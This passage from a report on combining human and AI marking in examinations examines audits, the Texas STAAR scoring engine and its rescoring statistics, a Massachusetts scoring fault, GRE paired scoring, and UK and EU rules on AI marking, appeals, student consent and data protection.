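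An audit needs to re-mark about as many scripts for a small examination as for a large one, which is a tiny share of a national examination but much of a single class's work. A lecturer who re-marks 50 of 100 essays and finds nothing wrong still can't rule out four serious errors among the other 50. For a class of that size, it makes more sense for people to mark and AI to check.

An audit also corrects only the scripts in the sample. If the audit finds too many errors, the board needs time to re-mark the affected group before releasing results, so it should set the acceptable error rate and reserve examiners in advance.

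### Keeping examiners in practice

All of these remedies depend on skilled markers, and using AI may reduce their number. Many examiners in England are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks each year. Williamson warns that if AI replaces much of this work, fewer teachers will bring an examiner's understanding of standards back to their classrooms. An exam board would also have fewer people to call on if the AI failed partway through the marking season. Training courses could replace some of this experience, but schools might give them low priority, and their funding could end after the first few years.

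Williamson presents this as a risk and does not measure how fast marking skill declines. The risk also depends on how examiners and the AI share the work. Examiners lose no practice if they mark every script and the AI only checks their marks. With routing, they see mostly uncertain answers and may lose their sense of what ordinary work looks like. Reviewers who only approve AI marks get the least practice, although they need the same knowledge to catch errors as they would to mark the scripts themselves.

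AI might also help people learn to mark. In *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking*, Wu, Goh and colleagues treat AI-supported marking as a way for graduate students to learn to judge research writing, which requires weighing several criteria at once and limiting personal bias. A trainee could mark a script, compare the result with an AI's mark, and work out why they differ. But a trainee who learns only from the AI may also learn to give marks in the low 60s, so the final comparison should be with marks agreed by senior examiners.

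A board that uses routing can preserve some of its examiners' skill by having each of them mark a random set of complete scripts every season without seeing any AI marks. The same scripts can serve as the audit. With 30 examiners, an audit of 300 scripts gives each only ten, so the board may need a larger sample to keep them in practice than to estimate the error rate.

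## Running mixed human and machine scoring in large examinations

Texas combines random checks with confidence-based routing on a far larger scale than any of the trials. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests of its state examination, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), in spring 2026, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026). A computer has scored most of the written answers since December 2023. Shortly before that, the state had redesigned the tests to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions, which take people a long time to score (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

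### How Texas scores a written answer

Each reading test in spring 2024 had two short written questions and an essay. Two people or the engine score the essay for ideas (0 to 3) and for conventions such as grammar (0 to 2). The two sets of scores are added, for a maximum of 10.

The engine is an older type of program that learns from human-marked answers. It measures features of the writing, such as spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, and features related to meaning. Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the company Cambium Assessment trained it. Cambium first used answers from earlier tests and trials. After the 2024 test, it retrained the engine on about 2,500 to 23,000 newly marked answers to each of the same questions, then rescored everything. For essays, it trained one model to predict the first reader's score and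 another to predict the second reader's, and combined the two.

Cambium fits the engine to thousands of human scores for each question, while a general language model such as ChatGPT can start with only a rubric. This distinguishes them better than state officials' claim that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, since a general model doesn't retrain itself between essays either. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, rejects the idea that "people are casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT", according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

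The engine scores every answer, but people give the final score for about a quarter of them. In spring 2024 the 9.7 million answers divided as follows:

| Group | Share of answers | Final score from |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 10% | People |
| Unusual answers, such as those with many words the engine had not met | 2% | People |
| Answers on which the engine had low confidence | 16% | People |
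| All other answers | 72% | The engine |

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so it cannot anchor them.

The last row includes answers that get an automatic zero, such as essays of fewer than nine words or essays copied almost entirely from the reading passage. In third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were mostly copied. Most of these zeros are probably right, but Texas removes these essays before it draws the random sample, so the check can't show how many of the zeros are wrong.

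### How closely the engine matches people

The random sample is the best evidence on accuracy because neither the engine nor a school chose the answers in it. On the short questions, the engine matched the human score 87% of the time on average, and two people matched each other 85% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.86 between the engine and the human score and 0.82 between two people.

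Essays were harder to score. On the combined ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, the engine matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed from it by at least two points on 7% to 13%. QWK was still between 0.86 and 0.92, because most of the differences were small compared with the spread of essay scores.

The engine's errors don't account for all of these gaps. In the report's comparison of single scores, the second model matched a human reader more often than the two readers matched each other, in every grade and on both criteria. The first model did better than the readers on some essays and worse on others.

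These results support using the engine for most answers, but they cover only one year's questions and leave out the automatic zeros. Cambium also evaluated its own engine, and the random sample included some answers it had used for retraining. This overlap probably mattered little, since agreement was similar on answers kept out of the training.

### What the rescoring figures show

A school district can ask for a person to rescore a student's written answers. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score does not improve and nothing if it does. Rescoring can't lower a score.

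Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2024 figure may not be comparable with all local counts, because Dallas alone said it sent more than 4,600 answers for review that year. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those that districts sent. The scoring engine had originally given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the other 42%.

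The 58% is not the engine's error rate. If the engine still scored about 72% of all answers, it accounted for a smaller share of the corrections than of the scoring. This doesn't show that people were less accurate, though. They score the answers that the engine finds difficult, and schools may have sent in more of one kind than the other. The error rates depend on how many answers of each kind the schools sent, as two invented examples show:

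| Scores sent for review | Engine's scores raised | People's scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from the engine, 14,489 from people | 15% | 39% |
| 30,000 from the engine, 34,489 from people | 26% | 16% |

Both examples fit the published totals, but people look much worse in the first and the engine looks worse in the second.

A raised score also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. On the two-point short questions in 2024, two human readers disagreed about 24% of the time. If a second reader is equally likely to be more generous or stricter, rescoring a random set of those answers would raise about 12% of the scores, and the upward-only rule would hide a similar number of reductions. Districts send the answers they think scored too low, so the share raised should be higher than 12%. In a July 2025 ruling against districts that had sued over STAAR, a Texas judge wrote that rescoring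 can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

The state's preferred figure is that fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers changed score. But districts requested rescoring for only about 2% of the students who took the tests, so the figure is little evidence about the scores of answers that nobody reread.

One result from 2025 is harder to explain as ordinary disagreement between scorers. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, compared with 35% of all the tests it sent. Nearly 40% of its third-grade tests rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring went up. This suggests a specific problem with scoring that test, perhaps in the engine, the automatic zeros or the human scoring. Breaking down the raised tests by how Texas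 first scored them would narrow down the cause.

### The 27,200 students with extra credit

In September 2026, Texas also announced that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on their reading tests. According to The Texas Tribune, this extra credit is separate from the 13,300 raised scores and unrelated to the engine. It came from an annual review of questions that students answer by typing a number, a word or a short phrase. Experts look for answers that deserve credit but do not fit the original scoring rules. For example, they might accept "ferst" for "first".

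The review covered more than 1.6 million tests and raised the scores of 1.7% of them. Nine schools and five districts got higher ratings as a result. More students gained from a change to the rules for very short answers than from all the rescoring of longer ones. Simple automatic scoring can also go wrong, but this kind of mistake is easy to correct for everyone at once, without anyone having to request a rescore.

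### Cost, speed and the districts' complaint

The Texas Education Agency says that scoring every answer by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Its officials also argue that writing is hard to score consistently and that scores given by humans also change when answers are rescored.

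The cost argument for machine scoring may soon weaken. Texas will replace STAAR with a new test in the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the new end-of-year reading test will have just one essay and no short written answers. Speed will matter more, because the law will require results within two business days of the end of testing. The state plans to hold the writing part in April, several weeks before the rest, to leave time for scoring. That would also give people more time to read the essays.

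The districts' main complaint is that the state attaches fixed consequences to uncertain scores. STAAR results help determine each school's rating from A to F, and repeated failing grades can lead to a state takeover. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, objects that the rating system allows for no margin of error. At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests sent for rescoring in 2025 received higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

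Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, wants changes that would restore confidence in computer scoring, not necessarily an end to it. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees "a bit of a trust problem" whether a person or a machine gave the score, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). According to the same report, nearly 90% of the districts that asked for rescoring had at least one score raised. That figure shows very little, since the average district sent about 250 tests and needed only one raised score to be counted.

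Rescoring also favours districts that can afford the risk. If Texas charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts paid about $2.6 million, or nearly $200 for each raised score. The Arlington district spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 tests in 2025, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That is about $50 per test, so the figure may include tests whose scores rose, which cost nothing. The money can be well spent. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six Arlington schools got better letter grades after the district appealed. But the principal of the Dallas high school doubted that its mostly low-income parents would risk $50 themselves.

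Texas has removed part of this barrier. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored essays when a student is one point below the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This directs human effort to the scores where one point matters most, and families don't have to know about the process or pay for it. It doesn't help a student who is several points below the boundary because their essay got a zero instead of a six.

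### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had a clearer fault in 2025. A computer also scores essays on its state tests, known as MCAS, and people give about a tenth of them a second reading. That summer, a third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed that students' preliminary scores did not match their essays. The district alerted the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault that had affected about 1,400 essays across the state. Cognia rescored them.

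If a random tenth of the essays had a second reading, those readings should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, which would hardly have changed the average agreement in a statewide test. A programme therefore needs to watch the averages and also investigate individual scores that differ widely from the human ones. Teachers can help if they see the essays and scores before the results become final, because they know what each student usually writes and can recognise an implausible zero that looks ordinary in a statewide report.

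### Pairing one person with one machine

Some admissions tests have a person read every essay. In the GRE, a trained reader and an ETS program called e-rater each score the essay. Under ETS's long-standing rule, the student gets the average of the two scores if they closely agree. If they don't, a second person scores the essay and the student gets the average of the two human scores.

This rule would probably have caught most of the errors in Massachusetts, because a zero from the machine and a six from a person would have led to another reading. It protects less against small machine errors, because the machine's score still counts for half of the average.

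Pairing a person with the engine on every essay also takes more human work than the Texas system. Texas had about 3.2 million essays in spring 2024 and sent 29% of them to people. Most of those had two readers, so people did roughly 1.8 million readings. Pairing would have required at least 3.2 million, and having two people read every essay would have required 6.4 million. A testing program that charges each candidate a fee can pay for the extra readings more easily than a state that tests every child.

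### What a large programme should check and publish

The Texas system is a good basis for monitoring. During testing, staff received daily reports on how many answers went to people and how well the engine agreed with them. The state could improve the checks by including some automatic zeros in the random sample and setting a limit on large disagreements for each question. Staff might then notice a problem like the third-grade one in 2025 before schools received their results.

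These random checks would also let a state test generative AI without risking anyone's score. The 2024 sample included more than 290,000 essays with human scores. A language model could mark the same essays, and the state could compare the model's large errors with the engine's before deciding whether to use the model. The tests of generative AI at ETH Zurich and in Estonia also compared its marks with human marks, but on hundreds of scripts.

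Rescoring should be free for families and should not depend on whether a district is willing to pay. Texas could extend its automatic rescoring to essays that score far below what the student's other answers predict. This would need limits, because a student can be good at multiple-choice questions and bad at essays. But it would help students with large scoring errors that the one-point rule misses.

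The 2024 technical report gives agreement data in unusual detail, which lets outsiders test the state's claims. Texas should publish its rescoring figures in similar detail. For each question, it should report how many engine scores and how many human scores it reviewed, how many it raised, and how many the new reader would have lowered. It should also rescore a random set of answers that nobody challenged. Without that comparison, a rise in requests could mean that scoring has become worse, or only that more superintendents have heard that requesting a rescore is worthwhile.

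## Rules, appeals and students' consent

Texas lets its scoring engine give the final mark for most written answers. In England, an exam board would break its regulator's rules if it let an AI marker do this for GCSEs. Universities have more freedom, but data-protection law and students' rights of appeal limit what they can do.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark qualifications, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Those rules define an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, says the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. The rule does not cover university degrees, which Ofqual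 does not regulate.

Ofqual (2024) objects to using AI as the sole marker for two reasons. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how it reaches a mark. Better technology could address the second objection, but even an AI marker that never made a mistake would break the rules until Ofqual changed its definition of an assessor.

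Ofqual supports using AI to check human marking and train new markers. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds that students expect trained people to mark their exams, and that they have a right to challenge the result, which is harder if nobody can explain the mark. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children.

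The e-Assessment Association wants faster change. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it argues that regulation should evolve with the evidence and not act "as a barrier to progress". Its main example is a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and people marked the responses on which the AI was less confident. The 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many marks were possible and how often two people agreed on the same responses.

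### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to evaluate learning outcomes. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage the systems' risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. A school or university that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell students that it helps decide their marks.

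The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, shows how broad the high-risk category is. It includes AI systems that propose grades for work counting towards a final result, even if a teacher makes the final decision. It also includes an AI tutor that writes progress reports, if teachers use those reports when deciding grades. A pronunciation tool that only helps students practise is not high-risk.

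The Commission exempts a tool that looks for unusual patterns in a teacher's past marking, provided a person investigates before changing any marks. This is close to having AI check human marks, but the exemption may not cover a system that marks every essay itself, because such a system also evaluates the student's work. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

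### UK law on automated decisions

UK data-protection law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Stricter conditions apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

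The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new law in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists "awarding grades" among decisions that may have a significant effect. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. For the involvement to be meaningful, a person has to consider the relevant information, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample.

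These tests would make it harder to reuse a defence from 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and a statistical model adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed for A-level students. According to an ICO statement in Computer Weekly, Ofqual said this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board officers were involved. Under the draft guidance, supplying data to a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its decision.

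The table gives the likely position of the five arrangements for hybrid grading. The Ofqual column applies only to qualifications that it regulates, and the last column covers the UK rules on solely automated decisions:

| Arrangement | Ofqual | EU AI Act | UK automated-decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks human marks | Allowed | Possibly exempt | Do not apply |
| A person and the AI mark separately | Probably allowed | High-risk | Probably do not apply |
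| AI marks first and a person reviews every mark | Allowed if the person exercises judgement | High-risk | Do not apply if the review is meaningful |
| AI keeps the marks it is confident about | Probably not allowed | High-risk | Probably apply to those marks |
| AI marks everything and people check a sample | Not allowed | High-risk | Apply |

The fourth row is the least certain. If people marked half of a student's answers and AI marked the rest, an exam board might argue that the overall grade was not solely automated. But no person would have judged the answers AI marked, and those could decide the grade.

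Where the UK rules apply, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the institution must explain the particular decision, let the student respond and contest it, and have a qualified person review it on request. The institution normally has one month to act. That could be too slow for a student whose university place depends on an A-level result in August.

The ICO's consultation closed in May, and as of November it had not yet published the final guidance. Details such as the rule on spot checks could change, but the safeguards are already law.

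### Academic judgement and appeals

Students in England and Wales can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement. The OIA defines these as matters on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A student can therefore complain that the university lost a page of an essay, but not that the essay deserved a mark of 74 instead of 68.

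Students cannot challenge an expert's opinion, but Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking could weaken this protection for universities. Students can challenge whether an expert formed an opinion at all, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact. Many universities plan to have an academic check and sign off the AI's marks. Wonkhe doubts that this would be enough, because reviewers tend to accept a mark they are shown.

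In a related case that the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. According to Wonkhe, the OIA accepted that the university could reasonably trust the marker's description of the marking over a detection tool's result. This fits the OIA's view that a university should not rely too heavily on a detector when accusing a student. But the case does not test Wonkhe's argument, because it concerned feedback and the university said no AI was involved.

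The argument is most convincing when AI alone marks an essay, because no expert has judged the work. It is weak when an academic marks the essay first and the AI only checks the mark. In the intermediate case, when an academic approves the AI's mark, the outcome should depend on whether the academic read and judged the essay, which a signature alone does not prove.

A university could reply that machines already score multiple-choice tests without an academic reading each answer sheet. Academics exercise their judgement when they write the questions and the answer key, and the university might say they do the same when they write the rubric for an AI marker. This argument works for one-word answers, where the key determines the score. But with an essay rubric, the AI marker still has to decide whether an argument is "good" or "excellent".

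Even a successful complaint would probably not lead directly to a higher mark. The OIA cannot decide that an essay deserves 74, but it could find the process unfair and recommend that an academic re-mark the essay. The risk for a university is therefore the cost of re-marking, which could be large if it used the same process to mark hundreds of students.

### What students accept

Students seem to object less to AI feedback than to AI marks. In Tian and colleagues' study, a science class unanimously rejected the idea of AI grading all their work but happily used AI to check drafts. Some students in the OPRAISE focus groups said they would feel "cheated" by AI marking. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI as a grader.

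Students' answers to surveys about AI marking may depend heavily on how the question is asked. Wonkhe notes that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should use AI in marking, but such questions often don't specify the kind of marking or whether a person would be involved. A student who rejects AI as the only marker might welcome it as a check on a tired human marker.

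A course at Imperial College London shows how AI marking can be introduced gradually. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) describes a compulsory software module with about 230 students. A language model assesses weekly coding exercises against a detailed rubric, and a conventional program turns its assessments into a mark that counts for a small part of the module. Students get feedback within three working days. Robert Chatley, who runs the system, compared its output with human feedback from earlier years and judged that the tool was usually right where the two differed widely. He still sensed an "undercurrent" of opposition, which suggests that accuracy alone may not persuade students to accept AI marking.

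Telling students about AI could reduce their trust in a mark, but hiding it is risky too. The MBA student suspected AI even though the university said there was none. In the feedback trial by Chevalier and colleagues, students did not know whether their comments came from a person or ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether students take comments less seriously when they know AI wrote them. A better test would give students identical comments and tell them at random that either a teacher or an AI wrote them.

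### Whether staff and students should follow the same rules

Imperial has strict policies on students' use of AI but appears to have no firm guidance on how much lecturers may use it in assessment. Students understandably call this a double standard. In *Talking to students about AI in coursework*, Ofqual treats undisclosed AI text in coursework as cheating and warns that a student can lose the whole qualification for it.

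Different rules for students and staff can be justified because they do different jobs. AI help can destroy an essay's value as evidence of what the student can do, whereas a lecturer's comments are not meant to test the lecturer. At Imperial, Thrishantha Nanayakkara reads each report, records about ten minutes of spoken observations, has ChatGPT organise them into written feedback and then checks the result. The student still gets an expert's opinion, in a form that is easier to read.

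Workload is a weaker justification for marking with AI. Copeland calculates that marking 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each, means reading and writing 85,000 words. But students are short of time too, and universities do not accept that as an excuse for submitting a chatbot's essay.

The charge of a double standard is strongest when staff hide their use of AI. A lecturer who presents an AI's mark as their own judgement misleads the student, much as a student misleads the lecturer by handing in an AI's essay. Universities can reasonably let staff use AI in ways that students may not, but if students have to declare their use, staff should too.

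### Privacy and consent

An essay can contain much more personal information than a name. A nursing student might describe their own illness in a reflective assignment, and anyone who knew the course could still identify them after the name was removed. If an AI then decided the mark without human involvement, the stricter conditions for sensitive data might apply.

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had improved or promised to improve how they handle personal data. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, explains that the changes include clearer information about how developers use personal data in training. The ICO accepts that some problems remain, such as how to remove someone's details from a model already trained on them. Heaton also stresses that an organisation using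 an AI tool remains responsible for the personal data it handles, so a university cannot leave data protection to its supplier.

A lecturer should not paste essays into a personal chatbot account. The university needs a contract that bars the supplier from training on student work and sets a deadline for deleting it. The university could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the marking may be less accurate. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, the best open-weight model agreed less closely with human markers than Claude Fable 5.1 did.

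A university will usually need a legal basis other than students' consent for marking with AI. Under UK law, consent has to be freely given, and a student who needs the mark to graduate may not feel able to refuse. The university can still let students choose a human marker, but it would then have to check that neither form of marking is more generous.

### What to tell students and what to record

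Before submitting work, students should know whether AI will help to mark it, what the AI will do, which company will receive the work and who will decide the final mark. A general notice such as "We may use AI to support assessment" leaves out almost all of this information. With their result, students should get an explanation of their own mark and instructions for challenging it.

The ICO's draft guidance recommends keeping a record of how a person was involved in a decision and an audit trail of the factors behind it. For marking, a useful record would contain:

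| What to keep | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| The work exactly as the AI received it | Did the AI get the whole answer? |
| The model, its version, the prompt and the rubric | Had the university tested this set-up? |
| The AI's mark, confidence and reasons | What did the AI recommend? |
| The human marker's own mark, and whether they had already seen the AI's | Did an expert form an independent view? |
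| Each later change, with the person responsible and the reason | Why did the mark change? |

The record should include the AI's stated reasons, but these are not a sufficient explanation, because they may not describe how the model arrived at the mark. A person who has read the student's work should be able to justify the mark from the work itself. The university should keep the record at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

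Suppose an examiner gives the Weimar essay 74, then lowers the mark to 68 after seeing the AI's 62. If the university doesn't record all three marks, the student learns only that an academic approved a 68. A record lets the student ask what in the essay justified taking off six marks, and the university can give the essay to a second examiner who has seen none of the marks.
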